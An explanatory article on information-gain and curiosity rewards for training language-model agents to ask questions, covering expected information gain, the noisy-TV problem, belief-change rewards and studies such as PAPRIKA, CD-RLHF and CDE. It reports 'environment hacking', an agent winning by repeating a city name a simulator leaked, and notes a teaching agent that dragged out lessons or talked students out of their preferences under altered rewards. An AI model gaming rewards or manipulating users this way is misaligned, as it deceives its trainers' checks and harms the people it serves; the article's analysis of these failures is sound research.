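# Information-gain rewards for training language-model agents to ask questions and explore

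## What an information-gain reward measures

An information-gain reward is a training signal that scores a language model on how much it reduces uncertainty, for example by asking a question that narrows the possibilities or running a search that brings it closer to the truth. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to something that responds, such as a person, a search engine or a computer's files, and lets it act over many turns. Agents usually start without some of the information they need. A medical assistant may not have heard all the symptoms, and a coding agent may not have opened the file that contains the bug. How well they do depends a lot on what they find out along the way, and language models were not good at gathering information by default. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) wrote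 in *LMRL Gym* that even the best models of the time rarely asked clarifying questions.

Since 2024, researchers have tried to train language-model agents to ask questions and explore, using rewards that draw on the statistics of experimental design from the 1950s and the study of artificial curiosity from around 1990. The two approaches are easy to confuse because both give high scores to situations where the agent doesn't know what comes next. But some unpredictable things are only noise, and a reward that doesn't distinguish them from things worth observing can train an agent to collect noise.

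### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose someone secretly picks one of eight animals, each equally likely, and a guesser has to find out which. Claude Shannon's information theory gives a number for the guesser's uncertainty, called entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the animals and p is the probability of each. Eight equally likely animals come to 3 bits. One certain animal comes to 0 bits, and a fair coin toss to 1.

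Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's work to score experiments. His measure starts from what the experimenter already knows, written as a probability for each possible state of the world. In the form now standard, the expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy before asking, less the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by how likely it is:

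EIG = H(target) − average of H(target | answer)

Nobody needs to have answered yet. The calculation uses only the guesser's current beliefs and the chance of each answer.

If four of the eight animals are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" leaves four candidates whichever way the answer goes, so entropy drops from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. "Is it the hedgehog?" splits the animals one against seven. A yes (chance 1/8) identifies the animal and gains 3 bits, while a no (chance 7/8) leaves seven animals, or 2.81 bits, and gains only 0.19. The weighted average is about 0.54 bits, roughly half the gain from the mammal question. This difference affects the length of the game, since halving the candidates every time finds the animal in exactly three questions, while naming animals one by one takes 4.4 on average.

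Lindley meant his measure for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. The same restriction applies to everything built on EIG. EIG counts a bit of information the same whether or not it would change what the agent does next. The value of information, by contrast, is how much asking improves the task's result, minus the cost of asking.

### Surprise, and the noisy television

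Suppose the guesser instead asks a question unrelated to the animal, such as "If you toss a coin, does it land heads?" The answer is as unpredictable as the answer to the mammal question. Either reply carries one bit of surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability the guesser gave to that reply. But all eight animals are still equally likely afterwards, so the entropy stays at 3 bits and the EIG is zero.

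An equivalent way of writing EIG makes the difference plain. It is the uncertainty about the answer, less the uncertainty about the answer that would remain for someone who already knew the target:

EIG = H(answer) − average of H(answer | target)

For the mammal question, the second term is zero, since anyone who knows the animal knows the answer. For the coin, the second term equals the first, so the information gain is zero. When answers are unreliable, the second term falls between these extremes. If the person answering gets the mammal question wrong one time in ten, its information gain drops from 1 bit to about 0.53, slightly less than that of the one-against-seven question when it is always answered correctly.

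| Question | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | What remains if the target is known (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four against four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One against seven | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Four against four, one answer in ten wrong | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated coin toss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A reward for surprise uses the first column and ignores the second. In the earliest work on artificial curiosity, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a "world model", a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and rewarding the agent wherever the prediction was wrong. This is reasonable because large errors mark places that the model hasn't learned yet, but it fails when the errors can't shrink. The standard example is a television showing white noise. The agent can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning a reward for watching.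 Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how noise affects a prediction-error bonus, using a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the goal, while agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel, slowed learning drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. The paper also provides decent evidence that the bonus works in more predictable environments. Across 48 Atari games, agents trained on one version of the bonus alone outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of them. The noise problem didn't appear in those games, which is why the team had to create it in the maze. The problem can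 also occur without true randomness, because a model too weak to predict something learnable will keep producing errors just as it would with a random screen.

Schmidhuber's own early remedy, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), was to reward learning progress, the change in the reliability of the predictions over time, instead of the error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compare the two rewards in modern notation. Let e be the world model's error on the latest observation. The older reward is e before the model trains on that observation. The later one, in its one-step form, is e before training minus e after training. In front of a noisy screen, the error stays about the same, so the expected reward approaches zero. In an unfamiliar but learnable room, the error falls and the agent receives the decrease as its reward.

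In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) considered rewarding learning progress but decided against it, on the grounds that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the model had to predict. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the scenes before and after it, and rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the features that this network learned. Leaves moving in the breeze reveal nothing about the agent's action, so training doesn't push the network to represent them, and the agent gets no reward for watching them.

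That filter removes noise the agent doesn't influence, but it fails when the agent has a remote control for the noisy television, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out. When the agent presses a button and a random picture appears, as with Burda's television, the picture is a consequence of the agent's action, so it gets through the filter.

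A single observation gives a very noisy estimate of learning progress, or how much a model has improved. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate the error that would remain once the world model had learned all it could, and they subtract that from the current error. This has the same form as the second formula for EIG, which subtracts the unpredictability that no amount of learning removes from the total. The reward beat both raw prediction error and a bonus for rarely visited places, but the test used a deliberately small grid world, so it is little evidence about large agents. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) connect the two traditions more directly by treating expected information gain about an environment as one of the later ways of making learning progress exact.

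### Rewarding a change of belief

Computing EIG for a real question takes some work. The trainer needs a list of candidate targets, a probability for each, and an estimate of how each candidate would answer. A cheaper reward is available in training, because the trainer knows the right answer. Ask the model, before and after each turn, how probable it thinks the right answer is, and reward the rise. If b(t) is the probability that the model gives to the true answer after turn t, the belief-change reward in its logarithmic form is

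log b(t) − log b(t−1)

ΔBelief-RL, among other methods, works this way. Suppose the hidden animal is an otter. The mammal question doubles the agent's belief in the otter from 1/8 to 1/4, so the reward is 1 bit. The coin toss leaves the belief at 1/8, so the reward is zero. Over a whole game, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the final belief minus the logarithm of the initial one, because the intermediate terms cancel. An agent therefore can't raise its total by lowering its belief in the correct answer and then raising it again.

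If the agent's beliefs are correct, its average belief change over a very large number of games with the same opening question equals that question's expected information gain (EIG). The belief change in each game, which is the reward, is the log probability of the hidden animal after the answer minus its log probability before.

The "before" part, averaged over hidden animals and with its minus sign, is −Σ p log p, which is the entropy before the question. The "after" part can be averaged separately over the games that received each answer. If the guesser applies Bayes' rule (the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence) to accurate starting beliefs, the hidden animals in each group of games occur exactly as often as the guesser's new probabilities imply. The average log probability in the group is then minus the entropy that remains after that answer. Adding the two parts gives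 the entropy before the question minus the expected entropy after it. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) states this identity in one line of its definition of EIG.

In one game out of eight, the hidden animal is the hedgehog. The hedgehog question then raises its probability from 1/8 to 1, for a reward of 3 bits. In the other seven games, the question raises the true animal's probability from 1/8 to 1/7, for a reward of 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, as before. The reward in any single game can be far from that average, so a bad question sometimes earns a large reward by luck. When answers are unreliable, even a good question can earn a negative reward. If the hidden animal is the otter, a wrong reply to the mammal question lowers its probability from 1/8 to 1/40, for a reward of −2.3 bits.

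The proviso about correct beliefs is a big one, since nothing guarantees that a language model updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model reads meaning into the coin toss, and after "heads" it raises four of the animals to 20% each and cuts the other four to 5%. Over many games the logarithmic reward for this comes to about −0.32 bits, so the unfounded update is punished on average. (A reward equal to the plain difference in probability would average zero here, and leave the mistake alone.)

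Taking the logarithm does not correct for an error in the starting belief. If a model starts with an unreasonably low probability of 1% for the otter and later corrects it to 12.5%, it receives a reward of 3.6 bits, more than the whole puzzle contains, regardless of what it asked in between. Hartmann and colleagues similarly object that the reward tracks one probability, which may change without any real gain in information. How much this matters in practice has to be tested on particular models.

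### How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, the model plays through an episode, such as a conversation or a game, and a program scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that text from high-scoring episodes becomes more probable. In the field's usual terms, which Abdulhai and colleagues use, the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the goal is a policy (a way of choosing tokens) that earns the highest expected total reward.

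The simplest score is an outcome reward, given only for the final result. It measures what people want, but a game won on the fifteenth question produces a single number for all fifteen questions, some of them excellent and some useless. Working out which turns deserve the credit is called credit assignment. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a car dealer who mentions a compelling feature and closes the sale several turns later. The algorithm has to connect the sale to that earlier remark. A reward at every turn, whether EIG or belief change, is largely an attempt to identify which turns helped.

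Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is one of two common training methods in work on question asking. It learns from pairs of possible replies to the same context, with one marked as better, for instance "Is it a mammal?" over "Is it the hedgehog?" in the opening turn. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model to keep the new model from changing too much. It doesn't require live games. Any measure that can rank two questions, including EIG, can produce the pairs. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that a fixed set of pairs can't adapt as the model's own questions change.

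Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) trains a model on its own attempts as it makes them. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an episode should go, which helps the algorithm tell whether a high score came from good decisions or an easy task. GRPO has no critic. It runs several attempts from the same starting point and compares each score with the group's average. If one attempt in four wins and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO makes the winning attempt more probable because it scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the others less probable because they scored 0.25 below it.

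When training compares each attempt's score with its group's average, the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all score the same. This is common on hard tasks with an outcome reward. In the plain version of this method, every token in an attempt gets the same credit from that comparison, so training reinforces a pointless question in a won game along with the good ones.

### Twenty Questions as the test bed

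Researchers first tested most of these ideas on 20 Questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. The game suits this research well because it has one hidden answer, success is easy to check, and estimating EIG takes little compute when there are only two possible replies. Twenty questions that each rule out half the remaining objects are enough to identify one among more than a million, so a player who fails with a list of a few hundred has asked poor questions, misused the answers or received wrong ones.

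In *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to identify one of 1,000 famous people. The agent was a small network, not a language model, and it chose from a fixed list of 500 questions. After every reply, the system updated the probability of each person using a separate table built from thousands of real users' answers. The agent asked all twenty questions, made one guess, and received +30 for a win or −30 for a loss.

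The paper describes the resulting credit problem. If the hidden person is Donald Trump, asking whether the person is the American president narrows the field far more than asking whether they have been married, yet both questions receive zero reward at the time. So the team trained a second network to predict a reward for each question from how the game later went. The agent won 89% of simulated games with the end-of-game reward alone and 94% with the learned reward. One version of the second network also received the hidden person's identity, which was known once the game ended, and it learned faster early on. Belief-change rewards also use the known answer to judge the turns, but this network learned to forecast winning and did not measure information.

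Hu and colleagues also compared their trained agent with a production system that ranked its questions with an entropy-based method. In simulation, where answers were nearly always right, the production system won about 95% of games, slightly more than the agent. Against real people, over 1,000 games for each system, its win rate fell to 71.3% and the agent's to 75.9%. Both drops are much bigger than the gap between the systems. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a score from a simulator with few wrong answers is a limited guide to how well a system will play with them.

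LMRL Gym, a 2023 benchmark from Abdulhai and colleagues, has eight tasks for language models, including a version of 20 Questions in which the model writes its own questions. Another task is a freer version in which the agent guesses a city and may ask anything. The 20 Questions task uses 158 objects, or about 7.3 bits if all are equally likely, so eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle identify any of them. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the person with the secret and answers the questions. To create training data, the team trained two small GPT-2 models on 1,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then had them play 100,000 games against each other. The guesser found the object in only 31% of those games.

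Training on them still helped. On a scale where 50 is the average of the recorded games and 100 is the best possible result, a GPT-2 model that only imitated the games scored 57.1. PPO scored 72.9, and the best reinforcement-learning method, which learned from the recorded games to predict the remaining reward, scored 87.1. GPT-4 scored 95.7 with some examples in its prompt and no training on the game. The benchmark's data originally came from a closely related model, though, which may have raised GPT-4's score.

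These numbers came from a reward of −1 for every question that failed to name the object and 0 for the one that did. Shorter games therefore scored higher, and because informative questions shorten games, the reward favoured them indirectly. It did not measure the information a question gained, so a question that halved the candidates received −1, as did asking a second time whether the object was a river.

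## Training on better questions and on won games, 2024 to February 2025

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, calculated the EIG of the questions a model proposed and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, introduced PAPRIKA, which trained a model to prefer episodes that succeeded in few turns, without measuring information. The two methods are early evidence on whether teaching a language model to seek information requires measuring it, or whether training on quick successes is enough.

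### Ranking questions by expected information gain

Mazzaccara and colleagues used one small open model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion parameters, for every role in the game. The questioner saw a list of eight things, four from each of two categories such as birds and mammals, and had to find the secret one. For each question it proposed, the same model in another role gave eight answers, each time treating a different thing on the list as the secret. Those answers split the list into a yes group and a no group, and the sizes of the groups determine the question's EIG. The questioner kept proposing questions until one divided the list in half. The game then continued with the answer to that question and the remaining candidates.

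Across 10,000 games, this produced 55,000 pairs of questions, each with one question worth exactly 1 bit and another worth less than 0.8 bits. The team trained the questioner on these pairs with DPO, using no labels from people or a larger model.

The 0.8 cut-off makes the contrast between good and bad questions cruder than it sounds. With eight candidates at the opening turn, a two-against-six split is worth 0.81 bits, so it counts as neither good nor bad, and only questions that single out one candidate or none count as bad. With four candidates left, a one-against-three split is also worth 0.81 bits, so only questions that rule out no candidates count as bad. The model mostly learned to prefer an ideal question to a nearly useless one, and the pairs contain no finer grading.

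In the tests, GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and the lists contained items absent from training. The last two columns below count only games the model won.

| Test set | Games | Games won, before → after DPO | Questions per won game | Average EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories, lists of 8 | 90 | 56.7% → 68.9% | 7.1 → 5.2 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Wider range of categories, lists of 8 | 90 | 51.1% → 61.1% | 7.5 → 5.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
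| Celebrities, lists of 8 | 90 | 71.1% → 72.2% | 7.6 → 5.1 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| Familiar categories, lists of 16 | 90 | 44.4% → 51.1% | 9.5 → 6.3 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| Concrete and abstract things, lists of 29 | 29 | 17.2% → 31.0% | 8.8 → 8.1 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

The drop in the number of questions is the best-supported result, and it was statistically significant on all four sets of 90 games. The rise in games won is less certain. The trained model won 11 more games out of 90 in the first row, which could plausibly be chance, and only one more on the celebrity set. Across all five sets, it won 237 of 389 games and the original model won 206, so the gain is probably real but modest.

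A player who just read out the names on a list of eight would win every game, in 4.5 questions on average. The trained model won 69% of its games in the first row and needed 5.2 questions on average in those it won. Its weakness was probably in large part an inability to keep track of the game, which asking better questions wouldn't fix. The EIG calculation assumes that the questioner remembers every candidate it has ruled out, and Mazzaccara and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a strong assumption for a language model. They also treat all candidates as equally likely, although a language model will favour some over others.

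Training did help with one failure of memory or logic, which was asking a question that an earlier "no" had already settled. In one game, with four birds and four mammals on the list, both versions of the model began by asking whether the target was a bird. After the answer "no", the original model asked whether it was a mammal, although only mammals remained. The trained model asked about large hoofed animals, which separated the elk and the buffalo from the fox and the hamster. In games with lists of eight from familiar categories, 74% of the original model's questions after a "no" gained no information, and training brought this down to 62%. After a "yes", the share was about 60% both before and after training. Some of these questions are unavoidable, because the player has to name the last remaining candidate to win, even though this gains no information.

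The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, on games containing only even-split questions. The resulting model asked fewer questions in the games it won, but its success rate fell from 56.7% to 46.6% on the familiar categories and from 71.1% to 46.7% on the celebrities. This suggests that seeing bad questions alongside good ones matters. But the comparison is imperfect because the best imitation model trained on 4,000 dialogues, while the DPO model trained on all 55,000 pairs.

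Going from animals to celebrities changes only the subject of the game, so these tests provide little evidence about transfer to other kinds of task. The same team came closer to testing this in *Boosting Questions' Effectiveness in Medical Interviews* (2024), a short follow-up in which a DPO-trained model had a higher success rate in medical interviews.

### Ten kinds of task with something to find out

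Calculating EIG requires a list of candidates, which a support agent doesn't have when a customer reports a beeping refrigerator. PAPRIKA requires only a way to check whether the agent succeeded, so Tajwar and colleagues could train on a much wider range of tasks. They built ten groups of tasks, all of which require the agent to work out hidden information over several turns.

| Task group | What the agent has to find | Turn limit | What responds | Training tasks won in at least one attempt |
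|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A person, thing or idea, from yes-or-no answers | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 84% |
| Guess my city | A city, from answers to open questions | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 96% |
| Customer service | The solution to a customer's problem | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 96% |
| Murder mystery | The culprit | 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 95% |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | 6 | Program | 45% |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | 12 | Program | 39% |
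| Cellular automata | A rule that turns one row of 0s and 1s into the next | 6 | Program | 74% |
| Battleship | Three ships on a grid | 20 | Program | 40% |
| Minesweeper | Every cell without a mine | 20 | Program | 47% |
| Bandit | The button that pays out most often | 21 | Program | 100% |

In the last group, named after slot machines, each button gives a reward with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. After 20 presses, the agent has to name the best button. To do well, it should quickly give up on the poor buttons and use most of its presses on the few that might be best.

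The right-hand column shows how often the starting model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters), won at all. It played each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, where it rarely won. For most tasks of this kind, nobody has an ideal strategy to copy, so the method depends on the model happening to play well on its own. To encourage this, Tajwar and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. To keep the text coherent, they blocked any token whose probability fell too far below that of the most likely one.

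### From episodes to a training signal

For each task, the team took the win with the fewest turns and paired it with a randomly chosen episode that failed or took many more turns. They chose the worse episode at random because always using the very worst would have made the data less varied. This gave 5,260 pairs, along with 17,181 winning episodes for the model to imitate in a first stage of supervised training. In the second stage, the model trained on the pairs with a loss (a number that training tries to reduce) made of two parts:

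loss = −log σ(β(R_win − R_lose)) − (average log probability of the agent's tokens in the win)

R is a sum over every token the agent wrote in an episode. Each term is the logarithm of the token's probability under the model in training minus the logarithm of its probability under the frozen original. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap in R between the two episodes counts. The first part is DPO applied to a whole conversation, excluding the words that came from the environment. It depends only on the gap, so training can improve it by making both episodes less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. The second part, the supervised loss, counters this by raising the winning episode's probability. In the four task groups where Tajwar and colleagues compared the two stages, the model did better after the second stage than after imitation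 alone.

This loss ranks an episode higher if it succeeds, and higher still if it succeeds quickly, but doesn't measure information. The word "curious" in the paper's title is therefore a little misleading for anyone who knows the work on curiosity bonuses. Tajwar and colleagues explicitly distinguish their approach from that work. They want an agent that gathers only the information a task requires, because exploring further would use up turns.

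PAPRIKA also leaves the credit assignment problem largely unsolved, because it ranks whole episodes. In one example that Tajwar and colleagues present as good play, the trained model finds an orca in nine questions, but one of them asks whether the animal is a shark, after the model has already learned that it is a mammal. (The original model failed to find the orca in all four of its attempts.)

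The team chose DPO because it needs less computing power than online training, in which the model keeps learning from its latest attempts, though they expected online training to work better. Later work, such as *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026), used online training with a reward for each turn.

### Choosing which tasks to practise

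Producing the episodes took more of PAPRIKA's resources than adjusting the model's weights, and many episodes teach nothing. If a task is so hard that all 20 attempts fail, there is no win to put in a pair. Tajwar and colleagues therefore wanted to spend their attempts on tasks with mixed results. They measured this with the coefficient of variation:

ν = standard deviation of the scores / average score

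In the test of this idea, each attempt's score was the number of turns it took, or 20 if it failed. If every attempt fails, all the scores are 20 and ν is zero. If half the attempts take 10 turns and half take 20, the average is 15 and the standard deviation is about 5, so ν is about a third.

Calculating ν for a task requires playing it many times, which the team wanted to avoid. They therefore assumed that similar tasks are about equally instructive, so that a few tasks can represent a whole group. Choosing a group then becomes a bandit problem of its own, in which the groups are the buttons and ν is the payout. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) adds each group's average ν so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely tried groups, then picks the group with the highest total. The bonus affects only which tasks the model practises, and the agent never receives it as a reward.

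In a small test, GPT-4o-mini sorted the secrets in the game twenty questions into easy, medium and hard, and the curriculum chose among those groups over three rounds of 250 tasks each. Compared with choosing tasks at random, it improved the average success rate by only 1.4% and the share of secrets found in at least one of four attempts by only 3.3%. The test didn't cover different kinds of task, where the curriculum would be most useful.

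### Wins that came from a mistake

In four of the ten groups, GPT-4o-mini both answers the agent and declares when the agent has won, and it makes mistakes. Tajwar and colleagues call it environment hacking when an agent benefits from such a mistake. In a game of guess my city, the agent wrongly guessed Santiago de Cuba. GPT-4o-mini replied that the city was Camagüey, even though it was instructed never to reveal the name. The agent repeated the name, and the game counted as a win.

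The team used two filters. In twenty questions, a program accepted only "yes", "no" or "Goal reached" as replies, and threw out the episode if GPT-4o-mini failed to give one of these in five tries. In all four groups, GPT-4o-mini also judged at every turn, in a separate conversation, whether the agent had really succeeded. The judge missed the Camagüey case. The team read 200 randomly chosen wins and found hacking in three (1.5%). The larger GPT-4o made far fewer of these mistakes, but it was too expensive to use throughout.

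An error rate of 1.5% is too low to explain much of the improvement in success rates, but it could matter more for the training pairs. PAPRIKA picks the quickest win out of 20 attempts, and an agent that was given the answer by mistake can finish sooner than one that had to work it out. Hacked episodes may therefore be more common among the preferred episodes than among wins in general, and the check of 200 random wins wouldn't reveal this.

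### What carried over to new tasks

After training on all ten groups of tasks, the model did better on new tasks from each group. Averaged across the groups, its success rate rose by 47% relative to its original value. It also needed fewer turns, and its scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following barely changed. The drop in turns is only indirect evidence of better questions, because Tajwar and colleagues didn't calculate the EIG of the model's questions.

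The model may have improved just because it practiced long conversations. To check this, the team trained the same starting model on 100,000 conversations between people and GPT-4, and it became worse at every group of tasks. But the team suspected that this training might have damaged the model more generally. If it did, the poor results are weak evidence about whether practicing ordinary conversation helps.

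The more important experiment left one task group out of training and then tested the model on it. On the bandit task, a model trained only on the other nine groups named the best button 62.25% of the time, up from 42.25% for the original model. Tajwar and colleagues also report improvements in all six groups they chose as representative for this test. The gain in Mastermind was minimal, even though the training data still included Wordle, a quite similar game. They caution that training might not transfer to some groups, or might even make performance on them worse.

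This is decent evidence that training on outcomes alone can teach a model something general about gathering information, but there are two reasons to be careful. First, some of the groups are similar, so a model trained without twenty questions can still learn from guess my city. Second, in the groups where a program responds, an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure. All six of these groups ask the model to write its reasoning and its answer between similar markers, so training on five of them could raise the score on the sixth just by teaching the format. The success rates don't show how much of the 20-point gain on the bandit task came from better choices of button.

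A second bandit test measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best button every time. Without training on this version, PAPRIKA's model had lower regret than the original model when there were few buttons, but the advantage disappeared as the number of buttons grew. This suggests a limit to the strategy the model learned. Tajwar and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning directly on bandit tasks might fix this, though the improvement would then come from training on the task rather than from transfer.

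## Curiosity bonuses and rewards for uncovering hidden facts, 2025

Tajwar and colleagues deliberately left curiosity out of PAPRIKA's training signal, but other teams included it in theirs in 2025. Two methods, CD-RLHF and CDE, reward a model for producing text that is unusual for it. Three other projects reward an agent for learning about a person, a set of unstated instructions or a simulated world. In one set of experiments, small changes to the reward formula led a teaching agent to drag out its lessons or talk students out of their own preferences.

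### Novelty in the model's own text

Developers often finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is known to make the chatbot's answers to the same prompt much more alike. To counter this, Sun, Chai and colleagues added a curiosity bonus in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which introduced the method as CD-RLHF.

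The bonus adapts the prediction-error reward that Pathak and colleagues used in games. The text so far takes the place of the scene, and the next token is the action. A small network receives a numerical summary of the text along with the chosen token, and predicts what the summary will be once the text includes that token. The bonus is

½ × (distance between the predicted and the actual summary)

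but only if the token wasn't the model's most likely choice. Otherwise the bonus is zero. As the network trains, its errors shrink on familiar kinds of text, and so does the bonus. Training adds the bonus, at a small weight, to the reward model's score and to the usual penalty for straying from the original model.

The noisy TV problem doesn't arise here in its usual form. The next text is the old text with one token added, so nothing about it is random once the network has the token. But this also means there is nothing outside the model to discover. An error only shows that the small network hasn't yet learned how the language model represents that text.

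Sun and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions. They scored diversity from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant that fewer word sequences recurred across ten answers to the same prompt. On summaries, ordinary RLHF cut the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's diversity from 0.40 to 0.21, and CD-RLHF raised it to 0.28 with no loss in the reward model's score. For the largest model, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, ordinary RLHF cut diversity from 0.36 to 0.12, and CD-RLHF raised it to only 0.14.

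Under the original rule, about 20% of tokens earned the bonus. When Sun and colleagues gave the smaller Gemma model a bonus for every token, its summaries were about as diverse as before, and the summaries' average score from the reward model fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, had a different problem. Models that train on maths with an outcome reward tend to settle early on one way of solving a problem and stop trying others. The obvious remedy is to count how often each kind of solution appears and reward the rare ones. The team tried this by sorting solutions into cells according to the model's internal representation of them, but most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones. They turned instead to the model's surprise at its own answer:

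B = −(1/T) Σ log(probability of each token)

where T is the number of tokens. This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is. An answer that the model was almost certain to write has a B near zero.

A reward for B alone would be easy to exploit, since gibberish is very surprising. CDE therefore caps it:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the task reward, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the main experiment κ was 3, α was 1, and the weight ω dropped during training. With ω at 1, the bonus can't exceed a third. A correct answer therefore gets a total between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67, so novelty can't raise a wrong answer above a correct one. An answer whose tokens typically had a 90% probability gets a bonus of about 0.11, and one at 72% already reaches the cap, so it gets the same bonus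 as gibberish.

Among wrong answers, the bonus makes confident ones earn less reward than hesitant ones. This seems to have helped the model's confidence distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference disappeared as training went on. The difference lasted when training included the bonus.

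The bonus improved accuracy modestly, raising a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% with ordinary GRPO to 50.6%. The gain depended on how the bonus was scheduled. A constant weight gave an average of 48.2%, the same as without the bonus, while the best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. The bonus was therefore useful as a temporary push toward variety, which is how Dai and colleagues present it.

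Their other bonus uses PPO's critic. They gave the critic several outputs, or heads, and trained each on its own random sample of the model's attempts. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates, with a similar cap. The estimates should vary most in situations that have rarely come up, and the team proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting, this variation is proportional to a well-established bonus for rare situations. With 16 heads, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

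Exploration may not explain this gain. In the proof, the constant of proportionality is √((1−ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the share of the data that each head sees, so the predicted disagreement is zero when every head sees all the data (ζ = 1). Yet with four-head critics, the score was 48.5% when every head saw all the data and 48.4% when each saw half. The method also averages the heads' estimates, which could improve training without exploration, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

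Neither method requires the model to find out anything from its environment, and critics argued in 2026 that novelty in a model's own output is not curiosity.

### Learning about the person in the conversation

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to teach a student without knowing whether the student prefers stories or hands-on activities. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model plays the student. After every turn, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model estimates the probability of each preference from the conversation. This classifier stays fixed during training. The agent earns a curiosity reward at each turn based on these probabilities, plus a score for the whole conversation from a reward model that doesn't take the student's preference into account.

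Adding a bonus to a task normally risks changing what the agent is trying to achieve. Wan and colleagues address this with potential-based shaping, a technique from a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell, which Eck and colleagues extended in 2013 to agents that can't observe everything relevant. Let φ(b) be any score for the agent's current belief b, called its potential. The bonus for a turn must have the form

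γφ(belief after the turn) − φ(belief before it)

where γ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under this condition, the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

The proof works because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for the belief-change reward. Over T turns, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀφ(final belief) − φ(initial belief)

The initial belief is the same whatever the agent does. If the interaction never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the first term vanishes. Every policy's total then shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The bonus can still speed up learning because it arrives right after a useful question instead of at the end.

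When a conversation ends, however, the first term doesn't vanish. The guarantee holds only if the trainer subtracts the remaining potential at the last turn, and Wan and colleagues don't list this step among their rewards. Suppose φ is the probability of the student's true preference, and the teacher raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The team multiplied their curiosity rewards by 9, so this teacher keeps 3.6 points that a teacher who never asked would not get.

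This gap in the argument is probably why the method worked. The reward model's score does not depend on the student's preference, so a teacher trained only on that score gains little by asking about it. If the bonus had really left the best policy unchanged, a fully trained teacher would still have gained little by asking.

The team compared several versions of the reward. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged pairs of conversations, one from a teacher trained with a curiosity reward and one from a teacher trained without it. The percentages below show how often Gemini chose the teacher trained with the curiosity reward, so 50% means no difference.

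| Reward at each turn | Adapts better: all students | Adapts better: story students | Adapts better: hands-on students | Better teaching: all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of the true preference | 75.25% | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
| Rise in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| That probability itself, minus ½ | 63% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
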